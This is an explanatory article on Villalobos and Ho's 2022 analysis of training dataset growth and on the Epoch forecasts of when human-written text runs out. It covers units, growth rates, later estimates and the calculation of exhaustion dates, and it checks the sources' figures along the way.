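# Villalobos and Ho's "Trends in Training Dataset Sizes" and the forecasts of when human text runs out

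## What did Villalobos and Ho set out to measure, and how?

Training data is the text, images, sound or recorded gameplay from which a machine-learning model learns. In September 2022, Pablo Villalobos and Anson Ho of the new research group Epoch (now Epoch AI) published *Trends in Training Dataset Sizes*, a short analysis of how fast the amount of training data had grown. They looked up the dataset sizes of more than 200 notable models and fitted a growth rate for each kind of data. Language datasets had grown by about 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year and vision datasets by about 0.1, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Two months later, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) compared that growth with estimates of how much text and how many images exist, and forecast in *Will we run out of data?* when models would exhaust them. The forecast takes its historical growth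 rates from the September analysis, so an error in those rates can carry over into the forecast.

Villalobos linked to the analysis on the forum LessWrong on 21 September 2022, and the November paper lists it with an access date of 27 September. Epoch AI's *2022 impact report* dates the organization's founding to April 2022, about five months earlier, and reports a $1.96 million grant from Open Philanthropy. Villalobos, a mathematician and computer scientist who had worked as a software engineer, and Ho, a physics graduate, were two of the seven founders. Jaime Sevilla was the director. In its launch announcement that June, Epoch AI said it aimed to work out when and how AI might change society as much as the industrial revolution did. It planned to collect data on past trends in machine learning and use them in forecasting models.

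The group wanted to track three quantities: dataset size, training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model) and parameter count (the number of values in a model that are set by training). Epoch AI had covered compute for more than 120 models in February 2022, in *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*, and promised to look at dataset sizes. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues had covered parameter count for 238 models in July 2022, in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*.

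### Why data had come to matter more

A language model reads text in tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. During training it predicts each next token, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the predictions less wrong. The usual measure of how wrong they are is the loss. A scaling law is an equation, fitted to many training runs, that predicts the loss from the size of the model and the amount of data. In March 2022 Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted one of this form:

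$$\hat{L}(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the lowest loss any model can reach, because text is never fully predictable. The middle term shrinks as the model grows, and the last term shrinks as the data grows. Adding parameters without adding data therefore cannot bring the loss below E plus the last term.

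Compute is limited, and a larger model needs more of it for each training token, so developers have to trade model size against the amount of data. Kaplan and colleagues advised in 2020 that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

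Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute calls for a little over three times as much of each. They attributed part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the training steps shrink over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made the shorter runs look worse than they needed to be. To test their finding, the DeepMind team trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and beat Gopher on a large range of benchmarks.

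Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter became the rule of thumb for compute-optimal training, which means dividing a fixed amount of training compute between model size and data to get the best model. Gopher had used about one token per parameter. The rule leaves out the compute needed to run the model after training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers have since deliberately gone well past the ratio, because a small model trained on extra data takes less compute to run. This practice, called overtraining, further increases the demand for data. By the time Villalobos and Ho published, there was a good technical reason to expect datasets would have to grow along with models.

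### Choosing a unit

There is no standard measure of dataset size, and Villalobos and Ho considered four. One is the number of raw bytes, but images and video contain a lot of redundancy. A 4K picture has several times as many pixels as an HD one, but not several times as much information. Compressing the files first would remove some of the redundancy, but the result would depend on the compression scheme. Measuring information content directly would be best in principle, but Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that reproduces the data) is impossible to compute in general, and other measures such as entropy are often hard to estimate.

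The remaining option was to count data points, using a natural unit for each kind of data. This has the opposite flaw to counting raw bytes, since a 16-by-16-pixel thumbnail and a 4K photograph each count as one image. The reasons for choosing it are mostly practical. *Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning*, the longer working document to which the analysis links, requires only that the numbers help in understanding progress and that a researcher can get them without too much effort. Papers usually report the number of images, tokens or hours of audio, or a figure that can be converted to one of these.

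Villalobos and Ho defined a model's training dataset size as the number of unique data points it is trained on. A model trained on the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, has a dataset size of 1.28 million whether it makes one pass through them or ninety. The D in a scaling law is instead the number of tokens processed, so it equals the dataset size only when no data is repeated.

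| Domain | Data point | Example of the conversion | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | word | 1 trillion English tokens is about 750 billion words | 79 |
| Vision | image | 3 billion images is 3 billion | 55 |
| Speech | word | 8 hours at 150 words a minute is 72,000 words | 13 |
| Games | timestep (one step of play) | 300 episodes of 20 timesteps is 6,000 | 12 |
| Recommendation | none stated | | 11 |
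| Drawing (text-to-image) | none stated | | 10 |

Sizes in different rows are not comparable, because the units differ and there is no agreed way to convert, say, images into words. Growth rates are comparable, at least arithmetically, because doubling means the same thing in any unit. But if images become sharper over the decades, counting them will understate how much the data used to train vision models has grown.

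Villalobos and Ho measured text in words rather than tokens because every tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) works differently, and older methods split text very differently from current ones. Sizes reported in tokens therefore have to be converted to words. *Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning* uses 0.75 words per token for English, German and Spanish and 1 for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. It describes these figures as mainly guesstimates and aims only for the right order of magnitude.

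Its worked examples suggest that this modesty is warranted. For GPT-3, it adds up the component datasets, gets 499 billion tokens, and records 374 billion words. But GPT-3 trained on only about 300 billion tokens, or at most about 225 billion words, so by the definition above the entry is at least two thirds too high. For translation, the document uses words as the unit in one place and sentence pairs in another, which makes a large difference. A 2014 system that trained on 348 million words is recorded as 36 million sentence pairs, about a tenth of the number. The document also converts the 11,940 hours of English used for the speech recogniser Deep Speech 2 into 9.8 billion words, when its own speaking rate of 228 words a minute gives about 163 million. The conversion multiplied by 60 one time too many. This error would matter if it went into the database, because there are only 13 speech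 models.

### The database

The collection is older than Epoch. Sevilla told the podcast host Daniel Filan (2024), in *37 - Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, that he and Villalobos began it out of frustration with how unquantitative the discussion of AI progress was, by writing down the resources behind about a hundred important papers. By September 2022 it held dataset sizes for over 200 models. To get in, a model had to meet one of four conditions:

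- its paper had more than 1,000 citations
- it advanced the state of the art
- it was of indisputable historical importance
- somebody had deployed it in an important context

The July study of parameter counts used nearly the same list. Villalobos and Ho then sorted the models into domains by the task each was built for. The six domains in the table total 180 models, and Villalobos and Ho do not explain why the table omits the other 20 or more.

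Each entry is a model, so a dataset is counted once for every notable model that used it. Ten image classifiers trained on ImageNet appear as ten points at 1.28 million images. This is reasonable for studying the data used to train notable models, but less so for studying how large a dataset people have managed to build.

The inclusion criteria also leave room for judgement, especially for recent work. In the compute study, Epoch AI acknowledged that a paper from the last year or two may be influential but not yet widely cited, and that the team made relatively subjective decisions in such cases. Those decisions most affect the last few years of any trend line.

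The database has since grown considerably, to over 3,700 models in November 2026 according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* (2026), though only some of those count as notable. Epoch AI has also changed its criteria for notability. It has raised the citation threshold from 1,000 to over 5,000, and a model can now qualify because its training run was expensive, which normally means it cost more than a million dollars. A growth rate computed from the current notable models would therefore reflect different selection criteria as well as a later date, and expensive models probably tend to use large datasets.

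### Fitting the line

To get a growth rate, Villalobos and Ho fitted an exponential to the models in each domain. Exponential growth means that size multiplies by the same factor every year. On an ordinary chart this is a curve that shoots upward, but the logarithm of the size rises by the same amount each year, which makes a straight line:

$$\log_{10} S = a + g\,t$$

S is the dataset size, t is the date in years, and the slope g is the growth rate in OOM per year. Suppose typical language datasets held a million words in 2000 and a hundred million in 2010. They grew two OOM in ten years, so the slope is 0.2, which means growth by a factor of about 1.6 a year, or a doubling every 18 months. Real models scatter widely around the trend line. In the parameter study, Villalobos and colleagues modeled this as a trend plus random noise in the logarithm, so a model at ten times the trend value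 is as far off as one at a tenth of it.

Rough conversions affect the estimated growth rate much less than they might seem to, because the trend is fitted to logarithms. If 0.75 words per token is wrong by the same proportion for every model, the whole line moves up or down but its slope doesn't change. Only an error that changes over time would alter the slope. This could happen here, since recent papers report tokens and many older ones report words, but a factor of about 1.3 makes little difference over three decades in which language datasets grew by several orders of magnitude. It would make a noticeable difference to a trend measured over three or four years.

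Sevilla told Filan that Epoch dates each model by its public release, because outsiders often do not know when training began. This shifts the trend line later, but changes its slope only if the delay between training and release grows or shrinks over time.

The choice of models is harder to dismiss. All the points are notable models, so the slope tracks the middle of a prominent group, not machine learning as a whole, where most projects are small and obscure, or the few largest training runs. The middle and the top can grow at different speeds. If small datasets drop out of use, for example, the fitted line gets steeper even if the largest dataset has not grown. This is a minor problem for a history of the field but a bigger one for a forecast of when text runs out, because the largest datasets will reach the limit first.

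## How fast were training datasets growing, and has the rate held?

Villalobos and Ho estimated in 2022 that language datasets were growing by 0.22 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year before rounding (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.28), and vision datasets by 0.09 (0.08 to 0.11). At these rates, language datasets grow by a factor of about 1.66 a year (doubling every 16 months) and vision datasets by 1.23 (doubling every 40 months). Later estimates for language are much higher, at 0.38 to 0.57 OOM a year, although the very largest datasets have grown more slowly than the highest estimate suggests.

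| Domain | Smallest to largest dataset (data points) | Growth (OOM a year) | 95% interval | Factor a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 100 to 2 trillion | 0.22 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 1.66 | 16 months |
| Vision | 2,000 to 3 billion | 0.09 | 0.08 to 0.11 | 1.23 | 40 months |
| Speech | 900 to 3 trillion | 0.21 | 0.17 to 0.30 | 1.62 | 17 months |
| Games | 700,000 to 400 billion | 0.09 | 0.08 to 0.15 | 1.23 | 40 months |
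| Recommendation | 100 million to 10 billion | 0.05 | 0.00 to 0.47 | 1.12 | 6 years |
| Drawing | 60,000 to 4 billion | 0.43 | 0.17 to 0.64 | 2.69 | 8 months |

Villalobos and Ho drew conclusions only about language and vision because the other domains had just 10 to 13 models each. The interval for recommendation ranges from no growth to nearly tripling every year. Most of the recommendation models competed for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, so they used the same dataset within a short period.

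Speech has a narrower interval, but its largest entry, three trillion words, is hard to believe. At 228 words a minute, that is about 25,000 years of continuous talk. The faulty speech conversion in *Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning* would give the same number for fewer than four million hours of audio. That is a more plausible size, so the database entry may well contain that error.

The text of the analysis also gives rates of 0.23 for language models since 1990 and 0.11 for vision models from 1998 to 2016. These differ from the table's rates because they cover shorter periods. The table presumably fits every model in the domain. The differences matter little, since both rates lie within the table's intervals.

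### Vision: two datasets and a jump

Around a third of the vision models from 1998 to 2016 used either ImageNet or MNIST, a much smaller set of 60,000 handwritten digits. A trend line fitted to these models partly reflects when researchers moved from one standard dataset to the other. The interval of 0.08 to 0.11 also looks more certain than it is, because models that share a dataset are not independent observations.

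A few much larger datasets appeared from around 2016. The largest was JFT-3B, with 3 billion images, about 2,300 times the size of ImageNet. At 0.09 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, that increase would take 37 years. Almost no datasets had between 1 million and 100 million images. This gap puzzled Villalobos and Ho, who attributed it to their small sample. They thought it was too early to say whether the new datasets would change the growth rate. Two months later, Villalobos and colleagues wrote that the historical trend had stopped over the previous four years, and put likely growth at 18% to 31% a year, or 0.07 to 0.12 OOM.

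More recent evidence on images is thin. Epoch AI publishes a table of language models and image-text models with its current estimate of data growth. The table lists 400 million data points for OpenAI's CLIP (January 2021) and 1.6 billion each for Google's ALIGN (June 2021) and PaLI (September 2022). All three datasets are smaller than JFT-3B, but they were used to train image-text models, and three are too few to establish a new trend for vision.

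### Did something change around 2015?

Language datasets grew by about seven orders of magnitude between 1990 and 2022. Until 2014, some notable models still used very little text, such as a deep belief network (an early type of neural network) trained on fewer than 200,000 words. After 2016, nearly every language model in the sample used more than 100 million words. The largest dataset had 1.87 trillion words and was used for FLAN, a Google model from September 2021.

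Villalobos and Ho saw signs of a similar transition in vision and speech, but warned that it might be an artefact of the small sample. They were not confident that language datasets had grown faster since 2014. They suggested that more efficient architectures such as the transformer, the design behind current language models, might have let developers use much more data. This explanation fits the timing poorly, since the transformer dates from June 2017.

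Their caution was justified. Epoch AI's later table lists 23 language models from 2017 to 2020 with dataset sizes below 100 million. Seventeen of them are listed at about 0.9 million or 2 million words, the sizes of Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, two small collections that researchers used to compare new designs. Some of the other six figures may not be word counts, because Epoch AI measures text-classification datasets in training examples, according to its *Epoch Database Guide*. Either way, small datasets were still in use after 2016, but the 2022 sample mostly lacked the models that used them.

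Large datasets also existed before 2015. The same table lists 33 billion words for Google's Word2Vec in October 2013 and 42 billion for Stanford's GloVe a few months later. Small datasets nearly disappear around 2021. Since the start of that year, the only language model below 100 million is a Microsoft code generator from 2023, and from 2024 on, no entry is below one trillion. Small datasets seem to have disappeared gradually, and several years later than in the original analysis.

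### Later estimates, and why they are higher

For the 2024 version of *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos and colleagues fitted a new trend to about 80 large language models released between 2010 and 2024. They found that training datasets grew by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, with an interval of 0.27 to 0.48. At that rate, datasets grow by a factor of 2.4 a year, doubling every nine and a half months. The interval barely touches the one from 2022.

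Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025), a chapter of its annual AI Index, gives a doubling time of eight months for dataset size, or 0.45 OOM a year. Epoch AI's current estimate is higher still, at 3.7 times a year, or 0.57 OOM. These estimates are probably not independent, because the next edition of the AI Index takes its model data from Epoch AI, and the 2025 figure may come from there too.

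One reason for the gap is the start date. The 2022 estimate of 0.23 begins in 1990, and the 2024 estimate begins in 2010. Both can be right. At 0.38 OOM a year, datasets would have grown by about 4.6 OOM between 2010 and 2022. That leaves about 2.4 of the 7 OOM for the two decades before, or 0.12 a year. But a later start gives a steeper line only if growth was slower in the early years and accelerated partway through the series, which a single straight line from 1990 hides.

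The growth rate probably depends as much on which models are counted. In Epoch AI's table, the median language dataset grew from 100 million words in 2018 to 7.6 trillion in 2024, or 0.8 orders of magnitude a year. The largest dataset of each year grew from 20 billion words to 18 trillion over the same period, or 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. The median grew faster because the table has fewer small datasets in later years.

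That dropout partly reflects which models get into the database. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) counts 87 notable models from industry in 2025 and one from academia, and academics were the most likely to train on only two million words. A fit to all these models therefore combines this change in who builds them with the growth of each developer's datasets. The fitted trend also can't rise faster than the largest datasets for long, because the middle of the range can't overtake the top.

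There is still good reason to think that growth sped up. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold, or 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOM), a year since 2020. In compute-optimal training, dataset size grows with the square root of compute, so it would grow by 0.35 OOM a year. That is close to the 2024 estimate and well above the 2022 one.

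Overtraining makes training datasets larger still. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that, in models with downloadable weights, the ratio of training data to active parameters has grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022 and is now 20 times Chinchilla's in recent models. This overstates the growth in data because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so the ratio also rises when developers activate a smaller part of the model. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter* shows that DeepSeek-V3 has 400 training tokens per active parameter but only 22 per parameter overall.

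### Words and tokens in the same column

Epoch AI's table also mixes its units. The database guide says that language datasets are in words, but many of the entries are plainly in tokens:

| Model | Released | Tokens reported | Entry in Epoch AI's table | Words, at 0.75 a token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 1.4 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 1.05 trillion |
| Llama 2-7B | July 2023 | 2 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 1.5 trillion |
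| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 2 trillion | 2 trillion | 1.5 trillion |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 3.5 trillion | 2.6 trillion | 2.6 trillion |
| DBRX | March 2024 | 12 trillion | 9 trillion | 9 trillion |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 15 trillion | 15 trillion | 11 trillion |
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 9 trillion | 6.8 trillion | 6.8 trillion |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 18 trillion | 18 trillion | 13.5 trillion |
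| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 14.8 trillion | 15 trillion | 11 trillion |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 36 trillion | 36 trillion | 27 trillion |

The two Llama 2 models show the problem clearly, since Meta trained both on two trillion tokens. The confusion has spread to publications that reuse the data. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) gives the language unit as words in the chart's subtitle but as tokens in the explanation above it. Stanford HAI labels the whole series as tokens.

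Treating tokens as words has little effect on the growth rate. It inflates an entry by 0.12 orders of magnitude (OOM), and most entries since mid-2024 are in tokens. In the worst case, where every earlier entry is in words, the mistake would add about 0.01 OOM a year to a 14-year trend and about 0.03 to a four-year trend, which is too little to explain the difference between growth rates of 0.22 and 0.57 OOM a year.

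### The largest datasets

For the largest datasets, which matter most to the forecast, the record holders give a rough check. FLAN held the record in the 2022 analysis with 1.87 trillion words. Alibaba's Qwen3, released in April 2025, used 36 trillion tokens, or about 27 trillion words. The dates are about 3.6 years apart:

$$\frac{\log_{10}(2.7\times10^{13}) - \log_{10}(1.87\times10^{12})}{3.6} \approx \frac{1.16}{3.6} \approx 0.32 \text{ OOM a year}$$

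Counting Qwen3's tokens as words would give a growth rate of 0.36 OOM a year. At the old rate of 0.22, the largest dataset would have grown from FLAN's size to about 12 trillion words by April 2025, less than half of what Qwen3 used. At the newest rate of 0.57, it would have reached about 210 trillion, nearly eight times what Qwen3 used.

The 0.32 figure is calculated from only two models, both chosen because they set records, whereas a fitted slope would use every model and average out the odd ones. Changing either endpoint therefore changes the result a great deal. Gopher, trained on 300 billion tokens, came out three months after FLAN, and growth from Gopher to Qwen3 is 0.61 OOM a year. Starting from Word2Vec's 33 billion words in 2013 gives 0.25. The 0.32 figure suggests that the largest datasets have grown somewhat faster than the 2022 rate, but its second digit is uncertain.

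Developers' secrecy makes it hard to extend the comparison. Stanford HAI reports that recent data is incomplete because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset sizes for several of their most resource-intensive models. Villalobos and colleagues had already left GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra out of the 2024 fit because their dataset sizes were undisclosed. They guessed from training compute that each model used about 13 trillion tokens, the same order of magnitude as the largest datasets they included. Epoch AI's table now lists GPT-4 at 4.9 trillion words, about half of what that guess comes to in words. It also lists xAI's Grok-1 at 6.2 trillion words, although the *synthetic pretraining tracker* (2026), a list of open-weight models, marks Grok-1's training tokens as undisclosed.

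Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) describes its "confident" records as accurate to within a factor of 3, its "likely" records to within a factor of 10, and its "speculative" records to within a factor of 30. A 30-fold error is larger than all the growth in dataset size from FLAN to Qwen3.

Epoch AI's table lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, at 150 trillion tokens, more than four times Qwen3's figure and over six times that of the smaller gpt-oss-20b, released the same day. Dividing gpt-oss-120b's estimated compute of 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP by six FLOP for each of its roughly five billion active parameters gives a similar number. If Epoch AI derived the figure that way, it counts the tokens processed in training, possibly over many passes, and is not a dataset size in the sense used here.

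Apart from that entry, Qwen3 still has the largest dataset in the table, which ends in August 2025. Later models with large datasets used fewer tokens than Qwen3, with 16 trillion for Moonshot's Kimi K2 in July 2025 and 23 trillion for Zhipu AI's GLM 4.5 in August. Stanford HAI's chart, from a February 2026 snapshot of the same database, stops at the end of 2025, so neither source gives a dataset size for a 2026 model. Epoch AI's dashboard of key figures, *Machine Learning Trends* (2024), still listed the size of language training datasets in June 2024. The November 2026 version tracks compute, chips, data centers and model capabilities, but has no series for training data.

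## How did a growth rate become a date for running out of text?

In a November 2022 paper, Villalobos and colleagues projected the growth of training datasets to estimate the exhaustion date, the year when the largest dataset would be as large as the data stock. The data stock is their term for the total amount of text or images in existence. The median exhaustion date was 2024 for high-quality text and either 2032 or 2040 for text of any quality, depending on how they projected dataset growth.

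The data stock is much harder to estimate than the size of a dataset, because it depends on guesses about how much people write and how much of that ends up online. The paper's estimates of the total amount of text differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

### From use to supply

The September analysis measured only how much data developers used, but some readers raised the question of supply in the comments. One argued that images are nearly unlimited, while good human text is finite and probably past its peak, since software generates more and more of what appears online. Another answered that video is limited too, even if all of it turns out to be useful for training.

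According to Villalobos and colleagues, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist estimated the stock of high-quality text in a 2022 essay, *Chinchilla's Wild Implications*, and used the Chinchilla scaling law to conclude that there was only enough for a compute-optimal model 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla. At 20 tokens per parameter, such a model would have 112 billion parameters and train on about 2.2 trillion tokens.

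This argument sets a maximum model size but no date. To get a date, Villalobos and colleagues needed to model how fast both datasets and the stock of text would grow.

### Two projections of dataset size

The simpler projection extends the historical trend by assuming that the largest datasets, about 2 trillion words and 3 billion images, will keep growing at roughly the rates from the September analysis.

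The trouble with this projection is that compute had grown unusually fast over the previous decade, and datasets may not keep growing at the same rate if compute slows down. The team therefore made a second projection from forecasts of training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues use the approximation that training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so a model with N parameters and D tokens needs

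$$C \approx 6ND$$

Compute-optimal training uses about 20 tokens per parameter, so N = D/20. Substituting this gives the amount of data that a given amount of compute calls for:

$$C \approx \frac{6D^2}{20} \quad\Rightarrow\quad D \approx \sqrt{\frac{20\,C}{6}}$$

For Chinchilla's training compute of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the formula gives 1.39 trillion tokens, close to the 1.4 trillion the model was trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated that a compute-optimal model with 10 trillion parameters would need 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP and 216 trillion tokens, and the formula gives 208 trillion. Nobody had trained a model anywhere near that size by 2022, so the second agreement shows only that the formula matches their scaling law.

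For future compute, the paper cites a forecast by Epoch AI. The forecast assumes that training compute will keep doubling every six months for a while and then gradually return to Moore's law, a doubling about every 20 months. Epoch AI gave 75% weight to a scenario in which the fast trend lasts about 8 more years, 20% to one with 12 years and 5% to one with 18. Putting its median values into the formula gives these dataset sizes:

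| Year | Compute of the largest training run (FLOP) | Compute-optimal tokens | Words, at 0.75 a token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10^25.90 | 16 trillion | 12 trillion |
| 2030 | 10^28.67 | 390 trillion | 300 trillion |
| 2040 | 10^32.42 | 30,000 trillion | 22,000 trillion |

Because the projected dataset size scales with the square root of compute, a compute forecast that is too high by a factor of 100 makes the dataset size too high by only a factor of 10.

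### How much text exists?

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of text in five ways, each with its own assumptions:

| Model | Main assumption | Stock (trillion words) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded speech | People speak or write 5,000 to 20,000 words a day, and devices record 0.5% to 50% of them | 146,000 | 34,100 to 428,000 |
| Internet users | Each user writes 10,000 to 100,000 words a year | 2,010 | 647 to 6,280 |
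| Popular platforms | YouTube, Twitter and blogs account for 5% to 40% of the internet's text | 441 | 121 to 1,460 |
| Indexed websites | The indexed web has tens of billions of pages with 500 to 50,000 words each | 221 | 52 to 6,530 |
| Common Crawl | This public archive of web pages adds 8 to 44 trillion words a year | 96 | 45 to 284 |
| All five combined | | 741 | 69 to 71,300 |

The paper calls this the low-quality stock, which is a little misleading because it covers all text, good and bad.

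The models' estimates differ partly because they count different things. Common Crawl contains text that anyone can download, while the recorded-speech model includes phone calls and private messages, which no developer could collect today. Villalobos and colleagues trusted the two most theoretical models least, and these produce the top of the combined range. They interpret larger amounts in the range as taking more effort to collect. A single rich company such as Google could very likely get about 100 trillion words, and all the big technology companies together could get about 1,000 trillion. Reaching 10,000 trillion would take a worldwide effort over several years to record people's messages, calls and video meetings.

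This reading is more useful than the median because datasets belong to individual companies, and the combined median of 741 trillion words is closer to what the whole industry could gather than to what one company could. By the paper's account, a single developer would therefore run short of text earlier than the median date suggests.

To project the stock of text, the team estimated each year's new text by multiplying the world's population by the share of people online and by a constant amount of text per user, then added up the years. The share online follows an S-curve, rising quickly at first and then leveling off. They tested the model on monthly submissions to the forum Reddit, which it fitted better than a plain exponential or S-curve did. The combined stock was growing by about 7% a year, and they expected that to slow to about 1% by 2100. Language datasets were growing by more than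 50% a year, so they would eventually catch up with the stock if both trends continued.

### The high-quality stock

Developers in 2022 mostly avoided training on raw web text, because books, papers and carefully selected pages gave better models. Villalobos and colleagues therefore made a separate estimate for high-quality text. They defined it as text that has passed a filter for usefulness or quality, such as peer review for a scientific paper, years of editing for a Wikipedia article, or upvotes for a web page shared on Reddit.

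They then looked at the contents of three large training datasets: The Pile, DeepMind's MassiveText and the dataset for Google's PaLM. About half was web text and other user-written content. Books made up 15% to 20%, scientific papers 10% to 20%, and code and news less than 10% each.

Villalobos and colleagues next counted what text they could. In the appendix, they put digitized books at 0.6 to 1.8 trillion words. They based this on two estimates, one from 10 to 30 million e-books of about 100,000 words each and the other from yearly publishing. They put scientific papers at 0.6 to 1 trillion words, from up to 170 million papers of about 6,000 words each. For code, they started with 21 to 65 terabytes of public GitHub repositories, counted about a quarter of that as source code, and converted it at 200 billion "words" per terabyte, which gave 0.3 to 4.2 trillion.

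Finally, they assumed that books, papers and code would make up 30% to 50% of a high-quality dataset, and scaled up the count to match. The result was 9 trillion words, with a 90% interval of 4.6 to 17 trillion. They assumed this stock of text would grow by 4% to 5% a year, in line with the world economy, because professionals write much of it.

The scaling up is the weak point, because nobody counted the good web text. Its size was inferred from the number of books, papers and lines of code, and from the mix that developers happened to use in 2022. If a developer found a way to use much more web text without making the model worse, the stock would be larger without any new writing. The interval of 4.6 to 17 trillion words covers uncertainty about the counts and the exact percentages, but not about whether the mix was necessary. If a tenth of the 741 trillion words in the combined estimate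 were good enough, the high-quality stock would be 74 trillion words, about eight times the paper's figure. Epoch AI later dropped the assumption of a fixed mix, which is one reason it changed the forecast.

### Images

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the number of images by combining a market-research estimate with a count from popular platforms, treating each second of usable YouTube video as one image. The combined median is 4.36 trillion images, but the printed 90% interval runs from 8.11 to 23 trillion, which excludes the median. The lower end is probably ten times too high, since 0.811 trillion would be consistent with the market-research estimate's own interval of 0.65 to 2.58 trillion.

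In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) did not try to separate good images from bad ones, because nobody had a reliable way to do so. In the summary, they advised readers to treat their estimates of image stocks as lower bounds, since they had spent less time on those estimates.

### The dates

These are the paper's median exhaustion dates, with 90% intervals in parentheses. Decimals are fractions of a year, so 2024.5 is the middle of 2024.

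| Stock | Extending the historical trend | From forecast compute |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024.5 (2023.5 to 2025.7) | 2024.1 (2023.2 to 2025.3) |
| Low-quality text | 2032.4 (2028.4 to 2039.2) | 2040.5 (2034.6 to 2048.9) |
| Images | 2046 (2037 to 2062.8) | 2038.8 (2032 to 2049.8) |

In the paper's abstract, Villalobos and colleagues expected low-quality text to run out between 2030 and 2050, but in the conclusion they wrote 2030 to 2040. The longer range fits the table better, since the table's median date based on forecast compute is after 2040.

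A simple version of the calculation fits on one line. If the largest dataset has size D and grows at rate g_D, and the stock has size S and grows at rate g_S, with both rates in orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, they meet after

$$t = \frac{\log_{10}(S/D)}{g_D - g_S}$$

For high-quality text, the dataset size D is 2 trillion words and the stock S is 9 trillion, a gap of 0.65 orders of magnitude (OOM). Datasets grow by 0.22 OOM a year and the stock by about 0.02, so the gap shrinks by about 0.20 OOM a year and closes in about 3.3 years. The paper dates the 2 trillion words to October 2022, so the gap closes in early 2026.

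This is a year and a half later than the published median, and slightly outside the published interval. The starting date probably explains part of the difference. Starting instead from September 2021, when FLAN came out with the largest dataset, moves the crossing to about the beginning of 2025. The rest may be because the paper uses ranges of growth rates and stock sizes, while the hand calculation uses one value for each.

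The forecast from compute is harder to reproduce. For high-quality text, Epoch AI's median compute forecast gives a crossing in 2024, which matches the published date. For low-quality text, it gives a crossing around 2034, but the published date is 2040.5. The 2034 date is slightly earlier than the one calculated by hand from the historical trend, which falls between 2035 and 2036. In the published table, the compute date is eight years later than the historical one. The team may have used a different compute forecast from the one they cited. Villalobos and colleagues described theirs as including scenarios where spending on compute rises to 1% of GDP, whereas Epoch AI stated that its forecast did not model spending.

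The historical projection's published median date for images, 2046, also looks too early. At 0.09 OOM a year, datasets would take 35 years to grow from 3 billion images to 4.36 trillion, reaching that size in about 2057, even if no new images were uploaded. The projection may have allowed for faster growth after the jump to much larger image datasets around 2016.

### How much does an error in the stock matter?

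Because datasets grow exponentially, a big error in the stock moves the date by less than one might expect. When datasets outgrow the stock by 0.2 OOM a year, a tenfold error is one OOM, and it moves the date by

$$\frac{1}{0.2} = 5 \text{ years}$$

Because training datasets grow exponentially, a rough estimate of the stock of text is enough for a rough date, but finding ten times as much text would delay that date by only five years.

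For low-quality text, the interval for the stock spans a factor of about a thousand, which should spread the projected run-out date over 15 years. The published interval for the historical projection is only 11 years wide, even though it is also supposed to include uncertainty about growth. It looks too narrow, unless the projection used faster growth than the paper's table reports.

An error in the growth rate shifts the date by more years when the stock is much larger than current datasets. Suppose datasets outgrow the stock by 0.35 orders of magnitude a year, which is roughly what the later estimate of 0.38 implies. The wait then falls from 3.3 years to a little under two for high-quality text, and from 13 years to about seven for low-quality text.

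### Did the team expect AI progress to slow?

Villalobos and colleagues estimated about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. Yet they wrote in their paper that developers would almost surely exhaust high-quality text before 2027 if trends continued.

The two statements are compatible because running out of high-quality text would not force developers to stop scaling. The team called its own assumptions unrealistic, particularly the assumption that nobody would find a way to learn much more from the same data. Unlabeled text had never been scarce, so researchers had had little reason to use it efficiently, and there were probably easy improvements left to find. Early signs of such improvements included models that look up documents while they run, which needed less training data, and a system called EfficientZero, which had learned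 Atari games from far less play than earlier systems.

Developers might also find better ways to pick good text out of bad, or train on text written by other models. Villalobos and colleagues noted that such synthetic data could make the stock practically infinite, but they did not know how useful or expensive it would be. Models that learn from text, images and video together might draw on all three stocks. Governments or large companies could also pay for new data, for example by recording people's screens on a large scale.

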